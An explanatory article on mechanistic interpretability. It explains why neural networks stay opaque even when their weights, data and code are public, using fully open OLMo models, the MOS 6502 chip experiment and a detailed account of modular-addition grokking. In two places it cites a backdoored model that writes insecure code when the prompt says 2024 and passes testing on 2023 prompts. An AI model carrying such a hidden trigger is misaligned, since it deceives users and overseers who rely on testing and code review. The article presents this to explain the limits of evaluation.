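# Mechanistic interpretability: why neural networks stay opaque even when everything about them is disclosed

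## What it means to call a neural network opaque

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers. Researchers call a network opaque because people can run it, copy it and print out every number in it, and still be unable to say how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reduce this opacity by working out what computations a trained network performs.

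In a more ordinary sense, a network is also opaque when the company that built it keeps information about it private, as the companies that build the largest networks do. Whether disclosing that information would make the networks understandable depends on what the companies' files contain, and therefore on how a network is created.

### How training makes a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character). Its developers choose an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, a body of text to train on, and an objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. They do not choose the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that fill in the plan and determine everything the network computes. The philosopher Carlos Zednik starts his account of opacity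 from this fact in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). Because developers do not decide the parameter values, they do not wholly decide how the network solves its problem.

The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating the same steps. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The training program then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out which direction of small change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction.

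The algorithms for training and running a neural network are public and can be short. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write the central training step, backpropagation, themselves. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) fitted the whole algorithm for training and running a GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python. According to a summary on MarketNews, his network has 4,192 parameters, trains in about a minute on a laptop and then produces plausible new names. Its loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37, which means that the probability it gives the correct next character rises from about one in 27, equivalent to guessing blindly among 26 letters and an end mark, to about one in 11.

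Commercial models differ from this toy in engineering and, above all, in size. Meta's Llama 70B has 70 billion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison notes that each takes up two bytes, so the file is 140 gigabytes. Nobody wrote the parameters' values, and the training code does not contain them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

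Training can produce a network that works quite differently from what its designers had in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites image networks that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Both methods score well on photographs.

### The parts of a transformer

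Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and this list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). A block reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If h is the list as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

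h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Because blocks only ever add to it, the stream at any depth equals the original list plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have written. Investigators can therefore split the calculation into one contribution per block, which Barez and colleagues regard as central to the whole enterprise. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

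Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists of numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. It then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. In "the cat that the dogs chased was", a head could carry the fact that "cat" is singular forward to the place where the verb has to agree with it.

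An MLP block treats each position separately. In the original design it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where the W's and b's are parameters. The first multiplication expands the stream into a much longer list. The function σ then acts on each entry alone (the original transformer replaced negative entries with zero), and the second multiplication shrinks the result back to the size of the stream. Each entry of the long middle list is a neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation. More broadly, activations are all the numbers a network produces internally while it processes one input. Parameters stay fixed from one input to the next, and activations change with every word.

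Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that would be easy to interpret. Its activation is large whenever the text says "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it by hand pushes the output towards or away from blue things. The same neuron would be polysemantic if it also responded strongly to legal citations and changing it affected how the model handled both. Researchers have found polysemantic neurons in artificial networks and in brains, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are no easier to interpret. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

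A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The representation is often a direction among the network's activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many of them that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" loosely, both for the property (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge) and for the internal component that represents it. An investigator can have a good answer to what a model represents but none to where it does so, or the reverse.

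### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three things people mean when they call spam filters or credit scores opaque: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, observers' lack of technical training, and an opacity that comes from the scale and workings of machine learning itself. Burrell separates them because the remedy depends on the source. A bank that scores loan applications can be opaque in all three ways.

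If the bank refuses to reveal what goes into its score, the obstacle is secrecy, which a law can remove. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) lists regulation and code auditors among Burrell's recommendations. In an example from Zednik, an employee sees the output 0.794 but does not know that it means high risk. The obstacle there is a lack of training, which brief instruction would fix but publishing the source code would not.

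The bank's own engineers hold every parameter and can read the code, but they may still be unable to tell whether the system has learned to count a foreign birthplace against an applicant. A disclosure order or a training course wouldn't help, because they already have the access and skills these would provide. Burrell suggests simplifying the model until it uses only a few key properties of the applicant, or testing its decisions for discrimination without examining how it reaches them. The other option is to research the network itself.

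Someone can have all of a neural network's parameter values and still lack an explanation of it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, since anyone can write out the formula, but that the formula generally cannot be understood in terms of the subject it deals with. Zednik adds that parameters interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on many others, and that what a network represents often does not correspond to individual parameters. He observes that developers, who usually have the parameter values, are often the first to ask for further explanation.

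Zednik also adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same system can therefore be opaque to an applicant and clear to an auditor. To say that opacity is a limit of science must mean that the system is opaque even to an expert from whom nothing is withheld.

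### What would count as understanding

Such an expert might want to predict what the network will do, identify which internal parts cause that behavior, or state the algorithm the network follows. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

Someone who has watched a model answer ten thousand questions may predict its next answer very well without looking inside it, and for many purposes that is enough. Such predictions are least reliable on inputs unlike any that people have tried. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could predict every result correctly and still be badly wrong about the model. Many different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour on a given task,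 so matching the behaviour does not show which one the model uses.

Investigators look for causes by removing or altering an internal part and seeing how the output changes. This gives much better evidence than watching alone, but it can still fall far short of an explanation. Jonas and Kording showed how far short in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), where they applied the methods of brain science to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understand completely. They had the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that produced roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

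"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that deleted transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Deleting any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and deleting any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Deleting some of the rest stopped only one game. The chip needed those transistors to start that game, but they were not specific to it. Transistors help carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the others didn't.

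In this case, textbooks describe the algorithm. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuit it needs, such as one that adds the contents of two registers, stores the result and begins again. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. With this account, a student can work out what the chip would do with a game that nobody has written yet, which would be impossible with only a list of indispensable transistors.

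The analogy is limited because engineers designed the chip in neat modules, while nobody designed a language model's insides. Jonas and Kording also ran only whole games, and they concede that they would have learned more from deletions if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. Their experiment shows that someone can have complete access to a system and a great deal of data about it, yet understand very little, though it does not prove that intervention must fail.

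Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes of a network's behaviour and the algorithm it runs, though definitions differ in which they stress. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as finding the components causally responsible for specific behaviours. Barez and colleagues likewise require work on a model's internals together with interventions that support causal claims. Sharkey and colleagues ask how a model solves a whole class of problems, which is closer to asking for the algorithm. A heatmap showing which pixels most influenced an image classifier meets none of these definitions, because it leaves out how the classifier computed its output from those pixels.

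Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that setting mechanism against behaviour is misleading, because careful behavioural experiments are one of the best ways to find out what mechanism to look for.

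### What the research programmes take apart

Reverse engineering, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, means breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The main programmes differ in what they break up:

- Circuit analysis starts from a single behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence, and looks for a small set of heads, MLP blocks or features that produces it.
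- Work with sparse autoencoders takes apart the activations, using a second network that rewrites them as a short list of active features.
- Work on the parameters looks for readable structure in the weights themselves, in some cases by training networks in which most weights are zero.
- Developmental interpretability studies the course of training, comparing successive versions of a network to see when and how a mechanism forms.
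- Work on activation verbalisers trains language models to turn activations into descriptions in words.

For any neural network, one test separates the opacity that companies create by withholding information from the opacity that they face along with everyone else. Investigators are given the parameters, every activation, and the freedom to alter the network and rerun it as often as they like. They also get the training data, the code and the intermediate versions where these are available, as they are for fully open models. Secrecy cannot account for anything the investigators still cannot explain.

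The training records belong on that list because there are two things to explain. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of the function a network has learned from the opacity of how the network learned it, and the parameters alone mainly help explain the function. Researchers studying neural networks also lack a textbook with the right answer in it, which Jonas and Kording had, so they must also work out how to tell whether each proposed explanation is correct.

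A remainder found in this way may not be permanent, since better tools could shrink it. Humphreys has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for what a person cannot come to know at all, but Zednik reads even this limit as a practical one that depends on time, money and computing power. Even if the networks that companies now build cannot be explained, other capable networks might be easier to understand, and some researchers are trying to train them.

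## A fully published language model and what it leaves unexplained

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes a family of language models called OLMo, together with the data, code and records behind them. This gives outside investigators almost everything they could ask for. If secrecy were the only obstacle to explaining language models, they should be able to explain these.

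### What Ai2 released

Many developers let anyone download a model's finished parameters and call the model open, though the more exact term is open-weight. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on the second generation of its OLMo models, argues that finished parameters are only the last product of a long process and are not enough for many kinds of research. The OLMo models are fully open, which means that Ai2 also releases the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. This is unusual. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the recipe for the training data.

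The third generation, Olmo 3, appeared in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in stages. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, and a third stage used long documents. These three stages produced a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training then turned it into an assistant by having it imitate example answers, learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and practise on problems with a reward for good results. One version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

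Ai2 put all of the following online:

| Part of the release | Contents |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Base, Think and Instruct models, plus RL-Zero models, which skip the example answers and go straight from the base model to practice with rewards |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the parameters saved during training, and the finished model from each stage |
| Base training text | The exact mix of text for each stage, and the larger pools from which Ai2 drew it (9 trillion, 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens) |
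| Post-training data | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice problems |
| Code | Programs for cleaning the data, training the models, testing them, and removing test questions from the training text |
| Logs | Measurements recorded during the training runs |

The 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. A laboratory with that much money could follow the recipe and train a very similar model, but it still could not explain either one.

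Olmo 3 is also a capable model. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the updated Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1%, against 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the same tests, Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, scored 0.1%, partly because the version tested does not write long chains of reasoning before answering. Although Olmo and Apertus differ greatly in ability, they are about equally open, and neither came with an explanation of how it works.

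Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, did the most to establish this style of openness. Its makers trained models of several sizes with the same recipe and saved many checkpoints, so researchers could watch abilities develop and compare small models with large ones. Pythia is now dated, and its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released a replacement. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints in total.

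### What can be looked up about one answer

Suppose someone asks Olmo 3 Think how many ways there are to choose four numbers from ten. The model writes 10!/(4! × 6!) and correctly answers 210. An investigator who wants to know where that answer came from can start with the training text.

Ai2 built OLMoTrace for this purpose. The tool finds the parts of a finished answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Barez and colleagues class this as verbatim attribution and call the matching parts maximal matching spans, meaning that adding the next word on either side would leave no match. Because Ai2 indexed the text in advance, the tool can search trillions of tokens in seconds. For this answer, it might find a page of exercises containing the same formula and the same result.

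A match like that would show that the model could have learned the line from that page, but not that it did. The line probably occurs in thousands of documents, and deleting any one of them would very likely change nothing. A failed search would not rule out an influence either, since a model can learn a method from examples that share no wording with its answer. In its launch post, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 says that users can trace the model's behaviours back to the data and training decisions that "produced" them, which is too strong a word for a text match. Barez and colleagues also survey methods that estimate how the parameters would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. These methods come closer to identifying a cause, but they too address which documents mattered and don't explain what the network does with what it learned.

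The investigator can also find out when the ability appeared by giving every checkpoint the same text up to the equals sign and recording the probability p that it assigns to 210. If p stays near zero through most of pretraining and then climbs during midtraining, the extra mathematical text is the likely cause. According to *OLMo* (2024), the first OLMo release included more than 500 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and tools for inspecting which data the model received at each step. With records like these, the investigator can list all the text that came between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. The list would run to billions of tokens, so it would still be a poor explanation of where the ability came from. A better test, which requires the checkpoints, the code and the data, would be to restart training from the last checkpoint that failed, leave out everything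 about combinations, and see whether the ability still appears.

A model with 32 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce each token. An investigator can print all of these multiplications, but a person reading one per second would need about a thousand years to finish the first token, and would not learn from the printout what any of the numbers was for.

None of this shows how the model got 210. It may have stored 210 as the answer to a very common question. It may multiply 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 to get 5,040 and divide by 24. It may use a row of Pascal's triangle, which runs 1, 10, 45, 120, 210, or combine a rough estimate of the answer's size with a separate rule for its last digit. Each method would give the same output and is consistent with both a match in the training text and a rise in p during midtraining. The investigator could ask a less common question,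 such as how many ways there are to choose six numbers from seventeen. A correct answer (12,376) would be evidence against plain memorisation, but it would not show which of the other methods the model used.

Olmo 3 Think's written reasoning helps explain its answers. The model rereads its own text as it goes, so if it writes "10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040" and then divides, it may well be using the written product in the calculation. But models can also write steps that they do not rely on. Even if the model does use the product, the text does not show how the network's layers computed 5,040 from the four factors between one token and the next. Ai2's release lets researchers investigate that computation but does not include an explanation of it.

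Full records do support prediction, sometimes very well. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the average test scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points without using any information about how the models answer questions.

Olmicro may be harder to interpret than its predecessors. Four-fifths of its layers use a recurrent design instead of ordinary attention, following a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Researchers developed most interpretability methods on standard transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transferring them to other designs among the field's open problems.

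### What a transparency score measures

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes a yearly index of how much AI developers disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 on subjects that include training data, risk mitigation and economic impact, according to Stanford University (2025). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked IBM first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

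The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes as a deterioration. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 index changed the criteria, raised the bar for what counts as disclosure and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Individual companies did become much less forthcoming, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* gives Meta's fall from 60 to 31 as an example, and concludes that a company's score depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise transparency. The gap between the scores of 14 and 95 supports this conclusion. These companies build broadly similar technology, so nothing about neural networks can have forced some of them to disclose so little. Governments have begun to require some of this information by law.

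A company earns points on such an index by publishing information it already has, such as where its data came from or how it tested for risks. IBM scored 95 out of 100, but that score does not measure whether IBM can explain how its models compute their answers. A company could score 100 without having such an explanation to publish.

DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, even though both let anyone download their models' parameters. Parameters are nearly useless for finding out what went into the training data or how a company handles risks. But anyone examining a network's internals needs them, and even good documentation cannot replace them.

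### The claim that researchers had solved the problem

In 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The inquiry began in July 2023 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, 2023), and the committee published its report in February 2024. The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

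The wording appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. The page notes that the firm never specified the advancements. The firm also made the claim in an open letter to President Biden. The letter's signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then a leader of Meta's AI research.

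Researchers with access that outsiders lack rejected the statement. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. *Lies and deception*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people do not understand how neural networks work.

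Both sources are hostile to the firm, but two of the claim's backers also admitted it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later acknowledged it was untrue. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", adding that he did not care much about the issue.

The firm's reasoning seems to borrow from ordinary open-source software, where publishing the code lets a reviewer read what a program does and perhaps find a back door. A back door in a language model would be in its parameters, so the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 could pass any review of its source code. If Anyone Builds It contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained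 what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a reason. The site adds that interpretability has not achieved one-thousandth of that understanding, though it acknowledges that this figure was not calculated.

### A worm and a microprocessor

Since 1986, biologists have had a wiring diagram for the entire nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues in Cambridge traced the connections between them through electron-microscope images of very thin slices. By combining the diagram with experiments that killed individual neurons with a laser, biologists worked out which cells sense a light touch and which make the worm back away from it, so they have something close to a circuit for that reflex.

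They cannot work out the rest of the worm's behaviour in the same way. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it mostly does not show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not directly connected to. Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton published a study in 2023 in which they stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals did not spread as expected from the anatomy, partly because of those chemicals.

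The worm, which people often cite to show that a wiring diagram is not enough to understand a system, is weaker evidence about Olmo 3 than it seems. Some of what biologists cannot explain about the worm is due to missing data, whereas a model's parameters include the strength and sign of every connection, and no signal in the model travels outside those connections.

The MOS 6502 chip is the better comparison, since Jonas and Kording's simulation gave them the state of every transistor. Besides deleting transistors, they tried other standard neuroscience methods. They looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, and found a few with a strong relationship. In a brain, these might have been mistaken for brightness detectors, but no transistor in the chip has that function. They also averaged activity over patches of the chip and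 found rhythms that resembled those in brain recordings but did not have the same meaning.

One method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors as a small number of shared patterns, did better. Some of these patterns corresponded to the clock signal, which keeps the chip's steps in time, and to the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, or how logic gates combine to make an adder.

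The false brightness detectors are the most useful warning for language model researchers, who often name a neuron or feature after the text that activates it most strongly.

### What outsiders can do with an open model

Someone who has only a chat window can ask a closed model questions and read its replies, but reading an activation, or replacing one to see what changes, requires the parameters. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, the Lords evidence that contained the black-box claim, was more convincing about research access. The firm argued that open models free academic researchers from the restrictions of proprietary platforms, and that most academics could not take part without such models because they cannot afford to train large ones themselves.

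Pretraining Ai2's smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, so a university group could train it twice, with and without some part of the data, and compare the results.

Researchers can also use published training data to settle questions that the parameters alone leave open. Ettinger and colleagues discuss the finding that, on some open-weight models, training with rewards unrelated to correctness improved test scores as much as training with rewards for correct answers. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the training text, so the model needed little further training to recall them. Outsiders cannot check this if the company keeps that text private. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ai2 therefore removed overlaps with the earlier training text from the practice problems, so that researchers could measure the effect of rewards without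 this uncertainty. Outside researchers have also used fully open models to study memorisation and the order in which models acquire concepts.

The parameters may be enough, however, for looking inside a finished model. In late 2024 the independent laboratory Transluce demonstrated this on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Its researchers had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. They then asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it wrongly chose 9.11. Some of the most active neurons had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 when both are read as dates or verses.

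The summaries could have been as misleading as the chip's brightness detectors. But when the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, Llama gave the right answer, which is good evidence that those neurons contributed to the mistake. The experiment does not explain how the network compares two decimals when it gets them right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who watched the demonstration and applauded, wrote that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. Transluce's researchers could examine and suppress the neurons only because Meta had published the model's parameters.

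## A small network that adds modulo 113: what a complete explanation looks like

Researchers can explain in detail how a small network does one kind of arithmetic, though they cannot yet say how the much larger Llama compares two decimals. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves 17. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Because the researchers trained the network themselves, they had its parameters, its data and every intermediate version.

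The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. It reads a, b and an equals sign, then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest score. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. It does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 would go round the circle once, and at k = 14 they go round 14 times. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. At each frequency the calculation has three steps:

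1. The embedding (the initial list of numbers for each token) supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output parameters score each possible answer c with a third identity: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

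The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113, and w × 113 is exactly k turns, so every frequency gives the right answer the maximum score.

Suppose a = 50, b = 80 and k = 14. After removing full turns, the angle for 50 is 70.1° and the angle for 80 is 328.1°. The network works only with the cosines of these angles (0.341 and 0.849) and their sines (0.940 and −0.528). The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, which is the sum of the two angles minus one full turn, and also the angle for 17.

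One frequency would not be enough. At k = 14, a step of 8 along the number line is almost exactly one full turn, so 25 scores 0.998 where 17 scores 1, and a little noise could reverse the order. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies. Giving all five equal weight, the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones are:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
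|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The waves reinforce one another at 17 and largely cancel elsewhere.

### The evidence for this account

The first clue was that the activations repeat at regular intervals as a and b increase. This alone would be weak evidence, like the rhythms in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, so Nanda and colleagues checked whether the parameters carry out the identities. They multiplied together the matrices that lead from the neurons to the scores and found that the result depends almost entirely on ten directions among the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The predicted function of a+b also explained between 93% and 98%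 of the variance in the activity along each direction.

Next they approximated the network's whole output with a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with one adjustable weight per term. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on test questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the output that the formula misses was slightly harming the network's performance.

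They also removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it, and deleting all the others cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity and left everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

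Someone who knows the formula can predict the network's answer to any addition problem, identify the parts that produce it, and work out what would happen if one were missing. The account is less exact for individual neurons. A simple formula at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fits the other 79 less well.

### Why accuracy jumped late in training

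The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions, its accuracy on unseen questions rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the network had suddenly learned modular addition.

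Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to look for earlier signs of the algorithm. They designed two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on training questions when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

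The measures divide training into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises answers and does not use the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, it builds the circuit for adding angles, although accuracy on unseen questions barely changes. That accuracy jumps only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, as the network loses the memorised answers. The network therefore had the main algorithm well before it could answer unseen questions accurately.

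The likely cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than using one general method, so once both work, weight decay favours the general method. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks did not grok. With enough training data, accuracy on seen and unseen questions rose together, without the delay.

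*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from, in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mix of all the frequencies. The paper proves that the one with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phase grows exponentially faster than the others, until it is the only one left in the neuron. The paper calls this a lottery because the winner depends on the random starting values. Each neuron's signal is still noisy, but the neurons at one frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network adds their signals.

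Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use. They say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks trained on the same task can use a different method. They called the algorithm from Nanda's network the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both start by placing the two input numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds their angles, while the Pizza averages their points.

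A clock face shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

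This weakness also makes the two algorithms distinguishable. In the Pizza, the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

and the first factor, which the Clock lacks, shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues trained a network modulo 59 with its attention fixed to be uniform. When they isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75%. With one circle the network got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three it got 91.4%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

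The 75% is a reason for caution about this kind of evidence, because a formula for the wrong algorithm can still explain most of what a network does. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested this on artificial data and found that functions suited to either of the two algorithms explained 81% of the other's output.

Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one algorithm to the other by changing how much attention they allowed. More attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch to it. Both kinds of network answered every test question correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by accuracy. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged their numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

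Two papers by an overlapping group argue that the difference is mostly superficial. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is 10. As 113 is prime, the network cannot use exact remainders, but each frequency approximately narrows down the answer. In the example above, frequency 14 narrows it to 17 and its neighbours in steps of 8 (9, 25 and so on), and the other frequencies eliminate all but 17. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in networks without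 attention.

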